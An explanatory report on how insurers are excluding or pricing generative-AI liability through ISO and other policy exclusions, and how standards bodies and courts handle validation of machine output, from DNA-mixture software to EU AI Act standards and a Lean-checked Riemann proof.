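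Many general liability policies work on an *occurrence* basis, which means the policy in force when the injury happened pays, even if the claim arrives years later. A firm whose 2026 policy excludes AI may therefore still be covered for an AI-written advertisement it ran in 2024. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* argues that the new exclusions may help such a firm, since insurers would hardly need to exclude AI in 2026 if older policies already left it out. Insurers can reply that the exclusions only state what they always meant. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) gives some support to both sides. It describes the exclusions as clarifying that general liability policies never contemplated the risk, but concludes that attaching one will generally reduce cover.

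An insurer adds the exclusion to the policy as an endorsement, which usually arrives with the renewal papers. The endorsements are short. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), one of the forms described below, fits on one page, headed by a warning in capital letters that it changes the policy.

### The three ISO forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that many American insurers use. It is unrelated to the international body that wrote ISO 42001. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* repeats one law firm's estimate that ISO forms underpin about 82% of US property and casualty policies. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI became available to insurers in January 2026.

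| Form | Part of the insurance it changes | What it removes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The third form belongs to a separate part that some firms buy for claims about goods they have sold or jobs they have finished.

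Suppose a furniture shop prints an advertising line suggested by a chatbot, and a rival recognises it as its own slogan and sues. The shop's lawyers cost $60,000 and the case settles for $90,000. Under a standard CGL policy with no AI endorsement, the insurer pays the $150,000, less any deductible, because Coverage B includes copying a slogan in an advertisement.

A shop facing a claim over AI-generated advertising would turn to its general liability policy, which would pay if neither CG 40 47 nor CG 40 48 were attached. With either form attached, the insurer can refuse the claim and the shop pays. CG 35 08 makes no difference, since the products part never covered advertising claims.

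The forms have different effects on a physical loss. The insurer HSB, which sells cover for AI losses, gives the example of water damage caused by following a chatbot-written installation guide for an appliance, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. If the shop had supplied that guide, CG 40 47 would exclude the damage, but CG 40 48 would not. CG 35 08 would exclude it from a separate products policy, because a seller's instructions count as part of its product.

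CG 40 48 is aimed at the claims insurers see more often. According to a study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, copyright claims made up 11.2% of AI-related lawsuits, and privacy and similar personal claims made up 10.2%. Many of the rest concern patents, discrimination or statements to investors, which general liability policies mostly don't cover anyway. The ISO forms therefore remove cover for a fairly small part of current AI litigation, though that part could grow.

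### What counts as generative AI

All three forms define generative AI as a machine-based system that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk based the wording on definitions from government and the association of state insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by the Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents.

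The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how the firm uses it. A shop that uses a large language model only to sort its email is still using a system that can write. The term "responses" is even vaguer. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* interprets the definition as leaving out older, non-generative tools, while AI Central thinks it also includes automated decision-making.

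Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated camera system that passes a whole run of defective products, so that one error leads to thousands of identical claims. This shows why AI worries insurers, but the ISO forms probably would not exclude such claims. The camera creates no content in the ordinary sense, so an insurer would have to persuade a court that a "pass" verdict is a response.

### How far "arising out of" reaches

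The forms exclude injury "arising out of" generative AI. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that, in insurance contracts, this phrase does not require AI to be the only cause of the loss, and the dispute may be about whether the AI was connected closely enough to the harm. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor.

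Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage says an AI exclusion could apply to a claim even if the contractor used AI for only one estimate and did the rest of the job by hand, if that estimate contributed to the accident (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The wording also doesn't specify whose AI it has to be. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* warns that using another company's tool may not avoid the exclusion.

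Policyholder Pulse, which writes for policyholders, does not expect courts to be generous to insurers. Courts generally read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. If any claim in a lawsuit is potentially covered, the insurer must usually defend the whole suit. Suppose a rival sues a furniture shop over an AI-generated slogan and also accuses its sales staff of disparaging the rival's sofas. Because the second accusation has nothing to do with AI, the insurer would probably have to pay the shop's $60,000 defence bill, even if the AI exclusion CG 40 47 lets it refuse to pay $90,000 for the slogan.

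Policyholders can also argue that an exclusion can't be read to remove nearly all of a policy's cover. Once firms use AI in marketing, scheduling, hiring and accounts, almost any claim has some link to it, and a literal reading would leave customers paying premiums for very little. Judges dislike that result. But the ISO wording is short and plain, and CG 40 48 leaves all of Coverage A in place, so an insurer that attached only that form could answer that the customer still had a great deal of cover.

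The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it would have to show that AI wrote the slogan. A journal would struggle to enforce an origin test like this. An insurer is better placed because it checks only the few outputs that lead to claims, its customer has a contractual duty to cooperate, and a lawsuit brings out drafts and chat logs that no editor would see.

### W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

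In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a much wider exclusion for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies (the last cover people who manage things such as employee benefit plans). The exclusion, quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes cover for claims arising out of any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". It lists several kinds of claim, including those over promises made by a chatbot, poor AI training or policies, breaches of AI laws, the company's own statements about AI, and regulators' demands that the company look into AI risks.

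The Berkley exclusion would not affect the furniture shop's general liability policy. But suppose the shop had hired an advertising agency, and the rival sued the agency too. If the agency's E&O policy had the Berkley wording, it would not cover the claim, even if a freelance copywriter had used the chatbot without telling anyone. The exclusion also applies to failure to detect AI content that came from someone else. Humanizers easily get text past detection software, so the agency could check every draft carefully and still be uninsured.

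Berkley's definition of AI is almost word for word the one the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2023 to help governments write AI policy. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That scope is reasonable for a policy discussion, but in an insurance contract it could include a spam filter or a credit score. Policyholder Pulse notes that many companies have used machine assistance of this kind for years.

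The exclusion also works against rules that rely on companies being open. Regulators and investors often encourage companies to disclose how they use AI, but Lathrop GPM points out that such disclosures could trigger an exclusion of this type.

### Why insurers fear AI losses

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, AI Central reports. He is more worried about one widely used model failing and producing thousands of claims at once.

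Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 AI claim. If the failures are independent, about 100 firms claim in a typical year and almost never more than 130, so the insurer can set its premiums to cover payouts of around $10 million a year. Now suppose that all the firms rely on the same model, which has a 1% yearly chance of failing for all of them at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails. An insurer that had set its premiums for independent failures would go bankrupt in that year.

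Real portfolios are somewhere between the two, and nobody has enough claims history to know where. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that exclusions let underwriters accept a customer they might otherwise reject. Verisk has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the forms, but the claim is plausible. A bakery that uses a chatbot is probably better off with a policy that covers fire, slip and delivery claims but excludes AI claims than with no policy.

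### Filings and actual use

Most American insurers have to file their policy forms with state regulators, so these filings are the best public record of what insurers plan to do. Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions. The title overstates the evidence, because the 2,369 records are filings, and nobody has counted the policies. If each record is one form from one company in one state, sixteen companies with three forms each in force in 49 states would account for 2,352 records.

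The Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* summarises an analysis by Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings. Seven insurers filed more than 60% of the AI exclusions, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone filed almost 28%. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a firm's main policy has reached its limit.

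Regulators have rarely objected to the exclusions. Insuraviews found that they had approved over 41% and rejected less than 1%. The rest were presumably still pending, or came from states where an insurer may use a form without waiting for an answer. Regulators had therefore approved at least 97% of the exclusions they had decided on. PYMNTS reports that The Information, a technology news site, put the approval rate at more than 80%. The difference is probably due to how it counted undecided requests. The few rejections were for overly broad wording, missing definitions, attempts to drop the duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

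Filing a form gives an insurer permission to use it, and some insurers file just to have the option. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. Filings also leave out much of the *surplus lines* market, where insurers cover unusual risks and mostly don't have to file their forms. Some of those insurers were using AI exclusions before ISO published its own.

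In July 2026 Lam did not know how many insurers were using the ISO forms. George Lewin-Smith, whose firm Testudo sells AI insurance, had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but he would benefit if they did. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real sign of adoption, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described a split market in which most insurers' policies were silent on AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, though there seems to be no count newer than the July one.

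There is even less evidence from actual claims. PYMNTS says an uninsured mistake by an AI agent is "no longer hypothetical" but names no firm that has had one. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July that no bellwether case yet showed how courts would read the exclusions, and Lyons was still writing about "coming" fights in December. This is unsurprising because the ISO forms have been in use for less than a year and liability claims often take several. McMullin expects the first disputes to be over D&O and E&O policies.

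### Insurers that sell AI cover

Other insurers have decided they can price the risk. Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty, Embroker and others sell standalone AI liability policies with limits from $2 million to $50 million, PYMNTS reports. Premiums run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. In March 2026 HSB, a Munich Re company, launched a policy for small businesses that covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from AI, which are roughly the losses that CG 40 47 excludes.

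Insurers' conditions for covering AI vary widely. Armilla tests a customer's model before insuring it and pays if the model later gets worse, the *Financial Times* reported in May 2025. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time at first and later only 85%, the policy could pay for resulting claims. This tests reliability directly, but it is demanding because someone has to define a correct answer and measure how often the chatbot gives it. An insurer can also accept an outside auditor's certificate instead of doing the testing itself.

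According to AI Central, QBE's endorsement pays fines under the EU's AI Act only if the customer can show that it complied with the Act's governance requirements. A firm that a regulator has just fined will sometimes struggle to show this, so the cover is probably narrower than it sounds.

Testudo took the opposite approach. It told the Big “I” that its planned policy would involve no "invasive, time-consuming audits". It would instead limit its risk by declining to insure companies that develop AI models or adapt them into their own products. A firm that buys this policy has little reason to change how it uses AI, as long as it uses AI made by other companies.

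Insuraviews expects some AI exclusions to be blanket and others to restore cover for AI use that the customer has disclosed and an auditor can check. The second kind would give customers a reason to disclose their AI use, which journals have mostly failed to give researchers.

### Why price can steer where exclusion does not

Suppose a firm's customer-service chatbot saves it $50,000 a year but has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. Having an employee review its answers would cost $6,000 a year and cut that chance to 0.5%.

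If a policy is silent on AI, the insurer pays any claim and the premium doesn't depend on how the firm uses AI. Review costs the firm $6,000 and saves it nothing, so the firm doesn't do it.

Under an exclusion, the firm bears the loss. Without review, it expects to lose 2% of $1 million, or $20,000 a year. With review, it expects to lose $5,000 and spend $6,000 on reviewing, a total of $11,000. It should therefore start reviewing, so exclusion works better than silent cover for this firm.

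That result holds only for a firm that knows about the exclusion and could pay $1 million. A firm with $200,000 in assets can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is $4,000 without review and $1,000 with it. Review costs $6,000, so the firm saves $3,000 a year by not reviewing. A firm that hasn't read its endorsement behaves as it did before the exclusion.

An insurer that prices the risk could charge, say, 30% more than the expected claims, which is $26,000 a year if the firm doesn't review its chatbot's answers and $6,500 if it does. A firm of any size that buys this cover saves $13,500 by reviewing the answers. It also learns from the quote which precaution matters, and it couldn't learn that from an exclusion.

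The small firm may still not buy, because insurance and review together would cost it $12,500 a year, against $4,000 for going uninsured. A cautious owner might pay for protection against ruin, but many would buy only if pushed by a customer, a lender or a law. The insurer also has to check that the review happens, or it will charge the low price for the high risk.

In none of these cases does the firm give up the chatbot, since $50,000 a year is more than any of the costs.

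### Steam boilers, cyber insurance and the dispute over private regulation

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers do this in practice. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can often control risky behaviour at least as well as a government agency. Insurers have claims data from many firms and lose money when they misjudge a risk. They can charge careless customers more, set safety requirements, inspect premises, advise on prevention, and refuse to pay if the customer ignored the terms.

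Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that claims about insurers' role as regulators are overstated, because insurers often lack either the ability or the incentive to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays for research into safer practices can't easily stop rivals from copying what it learns. One that imposes burdensome conditions may lose customers to one that doesn't. Insurers can also protect their profits without making anyone safer, by raising premiums, lowering limits or excluding the loss.

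Steam boilers are the best example for Ben-Shahar and Logue's side. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. It sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors checked customers' boilers for corrosion and cracks and could insist on repairs. Because the company paid if a boiler exploded, it had good reason to hire competent inspectors. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades.

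Legislation and better engineering account for part of the improvement in boiler safety, and insurers helped make both workable. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people, and American engineers published a standard boiler code several years later.

Hartford Steam Boiler, now called HSB, sells AI insurance to small businesses. AI will be harder for it to inspect than boilers. An inspector can see a corroded plate, and a boiler that passes in March is much the same in June, but a vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without the customer noticing. Boilers also exploded one at a time, whereas a fault in one model could cause losses for many policyholders at once.

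Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. Through the 2010s insurers competed hard for a growing market, often selling policies based on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. When ransomware claims rose, insurers mostly raised prices first. By the end of 2021 the broker Marsh was reporting that US cyber premiums had more than doubled in a year. That same year the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had so far done little to improve its customers' security.

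Insurers then began to set conditions. Many required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, before they would write a policy. In 2022 Travelers sued a customer, International Control Services, for wrongly stating on its application that it used this protection, and the customer agreed to cancel the policy. The threat of losing cover gives applicants a reason to answer honestly. But Travelers discovered the problem only after a ransomware attack, and a regulator would need to find it sooner.

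The history of cyber insurance fits parts of both arguments. Insurers did eventually improve some customers' habits, as Ben-Shahar and Logue would expect, but it took years of heavy losses and a fairly simple, well-known precaution. AI has no equivalent precaution yet. Standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, according to Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies AI risk evidence to underwriters (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her company gains if insurers believe her, but the figure makes sense, since stronger logins won't stop a chatbot from inventing a discount.

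AI Central argues that insurance could regulate AI faster than any government, because exclusions take effect at renewal without legislation. Exclusions are fast, but one that gives a firm no guidance on using AI more safely is not much of a regulation. The conditional policies come closer, though for now they are a small and new part of the market.

### What firms without cover do

There is no sign that firms with AI exclusions are giving up AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 leaders of contracting businesses, cited by Rosanes, 38% reported a measurable effect from AI in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. Exclusions were spreading through the policies contractors buy during the same period. In HSB's own survey, 91% of businesses planned to use AI. Neither survey compared firms with and without exclusions, so exclusions may have had an effect, but any effect was too small to reverse the trend.

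Many firms probably don't know that their cover has changed, and so carry AI risks they did not choose to take on. Kenneally told Hinton that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies, and Lucas reports that most brokers' clients have not checked the policies they have.

Large firms can also use *captives*, insurance companies they set up and own to insure themselves, as Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes. A captive can cover an AI loss when the firm's other policies each exclude a different part of it. The firm's own money is at stake, so it has a strong reason to monitor how its staff use AI. A small business can't realistically set up a captive. It can ask its insurer to exempt incidental AI use from the exclusion, as Jones Day suggests, but it has little bargaining power.

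Exclusions may have the most effect when someone else requires the insurance. Construction clients often require contractors to prove they have cover before they can bid, and Gallagher warns that the ISO exclusion could affect a contractor's bids and its standing with project owners and public bodies. The client would then be the gatekeeper, and the contractor would have a direct reason to limit its use of AI or pay for specialist cover.

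The firm's AI vendor often won't share the loss. Shumaker warns that a vendor's contract may disclaim liability or cap damages at a small amount, so a firm whose insurer also excludes AI can be left with the whole bill. If the firm can't pay in full, the person it harmed bears the rest, unless the law lets that person recover from the AI's developer.

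## Standards bodies and the tests that others borrow

Courts, buyers and regulators rely on standards bodies for reasons similar to those of a construction client that asks a contractor for proof of insurance. The client cannot assess the risk itself, so it relies on the insurer's judgement.

A *technical standard* is a document that sets out how to make, test or manage something. A committee from companies, laboratories and public agencies drafts it, invites comments, and publishes it once most members can accept the text. A voluntary standard can gain force when a law names it, a buyer writes it into a contract, an insurer makes it a condition of cover, or a judge treats it as a sign that a method is sound. American federal judges have a particular reason to ask about standards, because one of the *Daubert* factors is whether standards control how people use a technique.

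### A DNA standard from draft to courtroom

When several people have handled a gun, a swab from it contains a mixture of their DNA that is hard to separate by eye. American crime laboratories increasingly analyse these mixtures with *probabilistic genotyping software*. The leading programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, are statistical models, not chatbots, but they pose the same problem in court as other machine output, because nobody there can redo the calculation.

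With STRmix, an analyst first estimates how many people contributed to the sample and enters that number. The program then calculates a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(sample if the suspect contributed) / P(sample if the suspect did not)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the sample is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. A juror would have to multiply the ratio by the odds suggested by the other evidence to get the odds that he contributed. If the other evidence suggested odds of one to a million, a ratio of 1,000 would raise them only to one to a thousand.

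The standard for testing these programs began as OSAC's draft *Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2016). OSAC is a set of committees that NIST has run since 2014 to draft forensic standards, pass them to publishers and list the good ones on a registry. The AAFS Standards Board, part of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, published this standard as ANSI/ASB 018.

| Date | Step |
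|---|---|
| 2016 | An OSAC subcommittee produces the draft |
| November 2018 | The board answers comments on a revised text |
| December 2019 | The board approves the standard |
| July 2020 | ANSI, which accredits American standards bodies, approves it |
| April 2023 | A federal judge counts compliance in favour of DNA evidence |
| October 2023 | The Texas state laboratory in Austin adopts most of it |
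| May 2025 | The Austin laboratory adopts all of it |
| September 2025 | The board announces work on a revision |

Part of the delay comes from the duty to consult. The AAFS Standards Board (2018) recorded an objection that the text still did not apply retroactively to laboratories that had already tested their software. The published standard only advises those laboratories to review their tests. Adoption has also been gradual. In 2023 the Austin laboratory still lacked the parts on keeping records and documenting compliance, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*. NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the registry listed 262 forensic standards, and more than 290 laboratories and other providers were taking part.

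The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020) requires each laboratory to run its own tests of the software before using it on real cases, even if the developer has already tested it. The test samples must come from known contributors, include degraded samples, and cover the range of mixtures the laboratory intends to analyse. The laboratory must also test the effect of entering the wrong number of contributors, and keep its results for outsiders to inspect.

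The standard sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of samples. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader reviews and approves the evidence of compliance. A laboratory can therefore comply by measuring the software's error rate, whatever it is.

Compliance with standards has helped prosecutors. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a gun-possession case in the Middle District of Pennsylvania, Chief Judge Matthew Brann found the DNA software reliable. He held that its compliance with ANSI/ASB standards and those of SWGDAM, a working group of DNA specialists, weighed in favour of admitting the evidence.

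SWGDAM's guidance also draws authority from the FBI's quality standards. SWGDAM's draft *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module* sets minimum requirements for tests that those standards already make mandatory. Laboratories have to meet the standards to take part in the national DNA database, so few could treat them as optional.

### When a laboratory has not tested for the case at hand

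The limits of a tool's validation also give a judge grounds to refuse its output. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), San Diego police had stopped a car carrying Francisco Ortiz and three other people and found a handgun. The police laboratory decided that the DNA on the gun came from five people, and STRmix calculated that the sample was 542 million times more probable if Ortiz was one of them. The laboratory had tested STRmix on mixtures of up to five people, and the laboratory's manual classed larger mixtures as unsuitable. The evidence therefore depended on whether the sample came from five people or six.

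A person has at most two DNA variants, called alleles, at each location analysts examine, so an analyst estimates the minimum number of people in a sample by counting the peaks on a chart and dividing by two. Ortiz's expert, Dan Krane, saw twelve peaks at several locations, which would mean at least six people. The laboratory's analyst, Adam Dutra, thought two of the peaks were artefacts of the machine and said his best estimate was five people.

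Judge Gonzalo Curiel looked at how often such estimates are right. In a study of 31 laboratories, analysts miscounted the contributors in 64% of five-person mixtures and in every six-person mixture, always guessing too low. In the San Diego laboratory's own tests, the error rate on five-person mixtures was 45%. The car had also carried a mother and daughter, who necessarily share alleles and so produce fewer distinct peaks, but Dutra did not know this when he made his estimate.

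The government also argued that a wrong count did not matter, because underestimating the number of people mostly makes STRmix understate the case against a suspect. The San Diego laboratory's tests supported this argument. When the laboratory undercounted five-person mixtures, the highest ratio that falsely implicated anyone was 539, about a millionth of the ratio for Ortiz. But nobody had tested the effect on six-person mixtures, which the laboratory refused to analyse, and Curiel excluded the evidence.

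The judge held the prosecution to the limits of what the laboratory and the developer had tested, and he could do so without finding that STRmix was bad or that its answer was wrong. His opinion relies on SWGDAM's guidelines and a report by presidential science advisers, not on ASB 018, so it shows the influence of validation in general rather than of ASB 018 in particular.

*Ortiz* is atypical. In March 2025 the Superior Court of New Jersey refused to exclude STRmix evidence in *State v. Caneiro*. Judges normally let the jury decide disputes over whether an analyst properly applied a sound method.

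### Compliance without limits

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined whether ASB 018 makes laboratories find and state the limits that mattered in *Ortiz*. They checked the five validation reports in a public repository, all for versions of STRmix, against the standard's requirements. On a generous reading all five complied, but none ruled out any type of DNA sample on the basis of the errors found.

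The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories avoided the hardest part of the task in their reports by giving the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case never knows. New York City's laboratory did test its analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. The Maryland laboratory reported false negative rates of up to 16% and said the software had performed as expected, but it had not stated its expectations beforehand.

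Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the standard's wording. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong count, but they can do both without combining them in one experiment. The standard also doesn't specify who must do the work. Colorado's report opens with a memo indicating that STRmix's developer had supplied the summary and the data.

Five reports are a small sample, since 91 American laboratories use STRmix, and three of the five were written before the standard existed. Krane, the expert for Ortiz, co-wrote the paper, and he and another co-author often testify about this software. But anyone can check the main point by reading ASB 018, which defines validation as meeting "predetermined specifications" but never requires a laboratory to write those specifications down.

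The omission gives laboratories an incentive to leave their limits unstated. San Diego's laboratory had stated that it would not analyse six-person mixtures, and the judge used that limit against its evidence. A laboratory that states no limit is harder for the defence to challenge. The defence can still ask which mixtures the laboratory tested, but that takes an expert and a lawyer who knows to ask. If draft Rule 707 takes effect, judges will have to consider validation more often, and a standard that required explicit limits would help them more than the present one.

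### ISO/IEC 42001 and certificates for AI agents

A forensic validation study tests the software's output, whereas the best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies to the organisation that develops or uses AI. It requires a firm to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and likely effects of its AI systems, and audit its own performance. The firm also explains which of the controls suggested in an annex it applies. An outside auditor then examines documents, interviews staff and decides whether the firm's management system meets the standard and operates as described.

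A firm whose customer-service chatbot gives wrong answers 15% of the time can still obtain the certificate if it has identified the risk, put someone in charge of it and recorded a reasoned decision about what to do. The standard sets no maximum error rate. A certificate may also cover only one product or department, so a buyer has to read its scope before relying on it.

The certificate is useful because a firm that has listed its AI systems is more likely to notice when a vendor replaces one, and a buyer with 200 suppliers cannot test every chatbot itself. But it does not prove that a product works, because the auditor did not examine that.

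It is hard to say how many firms have a certificate, because many competing auditors issue them and any total has to combine their records. A certificate may also cover anything from a small team to a multinational.

Newer schemes for *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, try to test the product too. AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines management requirements with repeated technical tests of the agent. The company also arranges insurance for agents that pass, as Hartford Steam Boiler did for boilers. This gives it a reason to test carefully, if it or its partners would lose money on a bad agent, but also a reason to certify more customers. The scheme is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

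### Europe's late standards

The European Union gives some standards more legal weight than an American court does. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A firm may instead show that it complies in another way, but this is likely to cost more and carries more risk.

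The Commission had originally asked for the standards by April 2025. The first, EN 18286, was adopted more than a year late, on July 12, 2026, and took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems, and that other standards in the series are still to come. Like ISO 42001, EN 18286 tests how a company organises its work, but it follows the requirements of the AI Act.

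Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, wrote on his blog that the delay happened because the subject was complex, the standards organisations had few resources, the committee was one of the largest in memory and had to reach consensus, and no international standard covered some of the Act's requirements.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well. They will hold comments from the consultation for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), and they called the measure exceptional and temporary. A company may therefore have to build its paperwork around a text with known faults, then change it when the revision appears.

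On July 8, 2026, four days before EN 18286 was adopted, EU legislators also delayed the Act through European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Act will now take full effect in 2028 instead of 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had argued that companies could not reasonably prepare without the standards, so a committee with no power to legislate had, in practice, helped to set the date of a law.

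### Who sits on the committees

Large companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings on a standard that will determine what they have to prove. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the openness of the process and the range of experts on JTC 21, the joint committee that writes the European AI standards. On November 27, 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The AI Standards Hub had already noted that people who wanted to follow the work used to need access to committee meetings, or had to piece together minutes and draft plans.

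Secrecy makes undue influence hard to rule out, but it doesn't prove that companies weakened the text. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, took part in developing EN 18286 from the beginning and welcomed the result. But a single consumer seat may have little influence when industry holds many. The best evidence would be a comparison of successive drafts showing who asked for each change, but outsiders can't make one while the drafts and comments stay private.

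Developers can have influence without lobbying. Jin and colleagues noticed that the DNA validation reports resembled one another, partly because laboratories used a reporting template from STRmix's developer. A busy laboratory has good reason to accept such help, but the template shapes what a court sees.

Another problem is that standards are revised slowly. Work on a new version of ASB 018 began five years after publication, while laboratories moved through several versions of STRmix. To account for such changes, the standard requires laboratories to decide whether each one needs a new test. This is workable for a program with documented updates, but much harder for a chatbot whose model changes without notice.

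### AI-written contributions to the standards themselves

Standards bodies also receive text that AI may have helped to write, but outright refusals seem to be rare. These bodies have had less reason than prosecutors to refuse such text, because a committee discusses and amends it and no single contributor vouches for the final version.

Standards bodies are mainly concerned about ownership and confidentiality. ISO and IEC sell their standards, so they need to own the copyright, and in the United States text that a machine wrote without enough human control has none. They therefore have a reason to ask how a text was written, even when it is excellent. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes both journals and standards, requires authors to declare AI-generated text in their papers, much as ICMJE and COPE recommend.

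The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, lets anyone submit a draft if they can license the text to it. It then looks for rough consensus. To reach the highest level, a specification needs at least two independent implementations that work together. It matters little whether a chatbot drafted the document if two teams can use it to build programs that exchange data.

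AI could still overwhelm these bodies with comments. Many promise to consider every comment, and the AAFS Standards Board's 2018 file records a resolution for each one. A person with a chatbot could send hundreds of plausible comments in an afternoon, and volunteers would have to answer them.

### A proof that a computer could check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct.

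The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four criteria for judging AI-made Lean proofs nine days before, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers applied them:

1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined, so Alpöge could not word it to suit his proof.
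2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker and several others, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

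None of these criteria depends on who or what wrote the proof. The volunteers allowed for a dishonest author by running the final checks on an inert copy, so that hidden malicious code could not interfere. Because they tested only the proof itself, a mathematician who lied about using AI would gain nothing, and a detector that flagged the proof as machine-made would add no useful information. A test of origin might give a different result. On a strict reading, the *Annals of Mathematics* ban on AI-generated papers would require the journal to turn away a proof that Lean's maintainers certified in a day.

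*“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), from the Chinese science news site 科学网, reports that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge did not publish it. When the proof was certified, nobody understood it as a whole. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. Lean could establish that the theorem is true, but a prize committee or a journal may also want ideas that people can follow and use.

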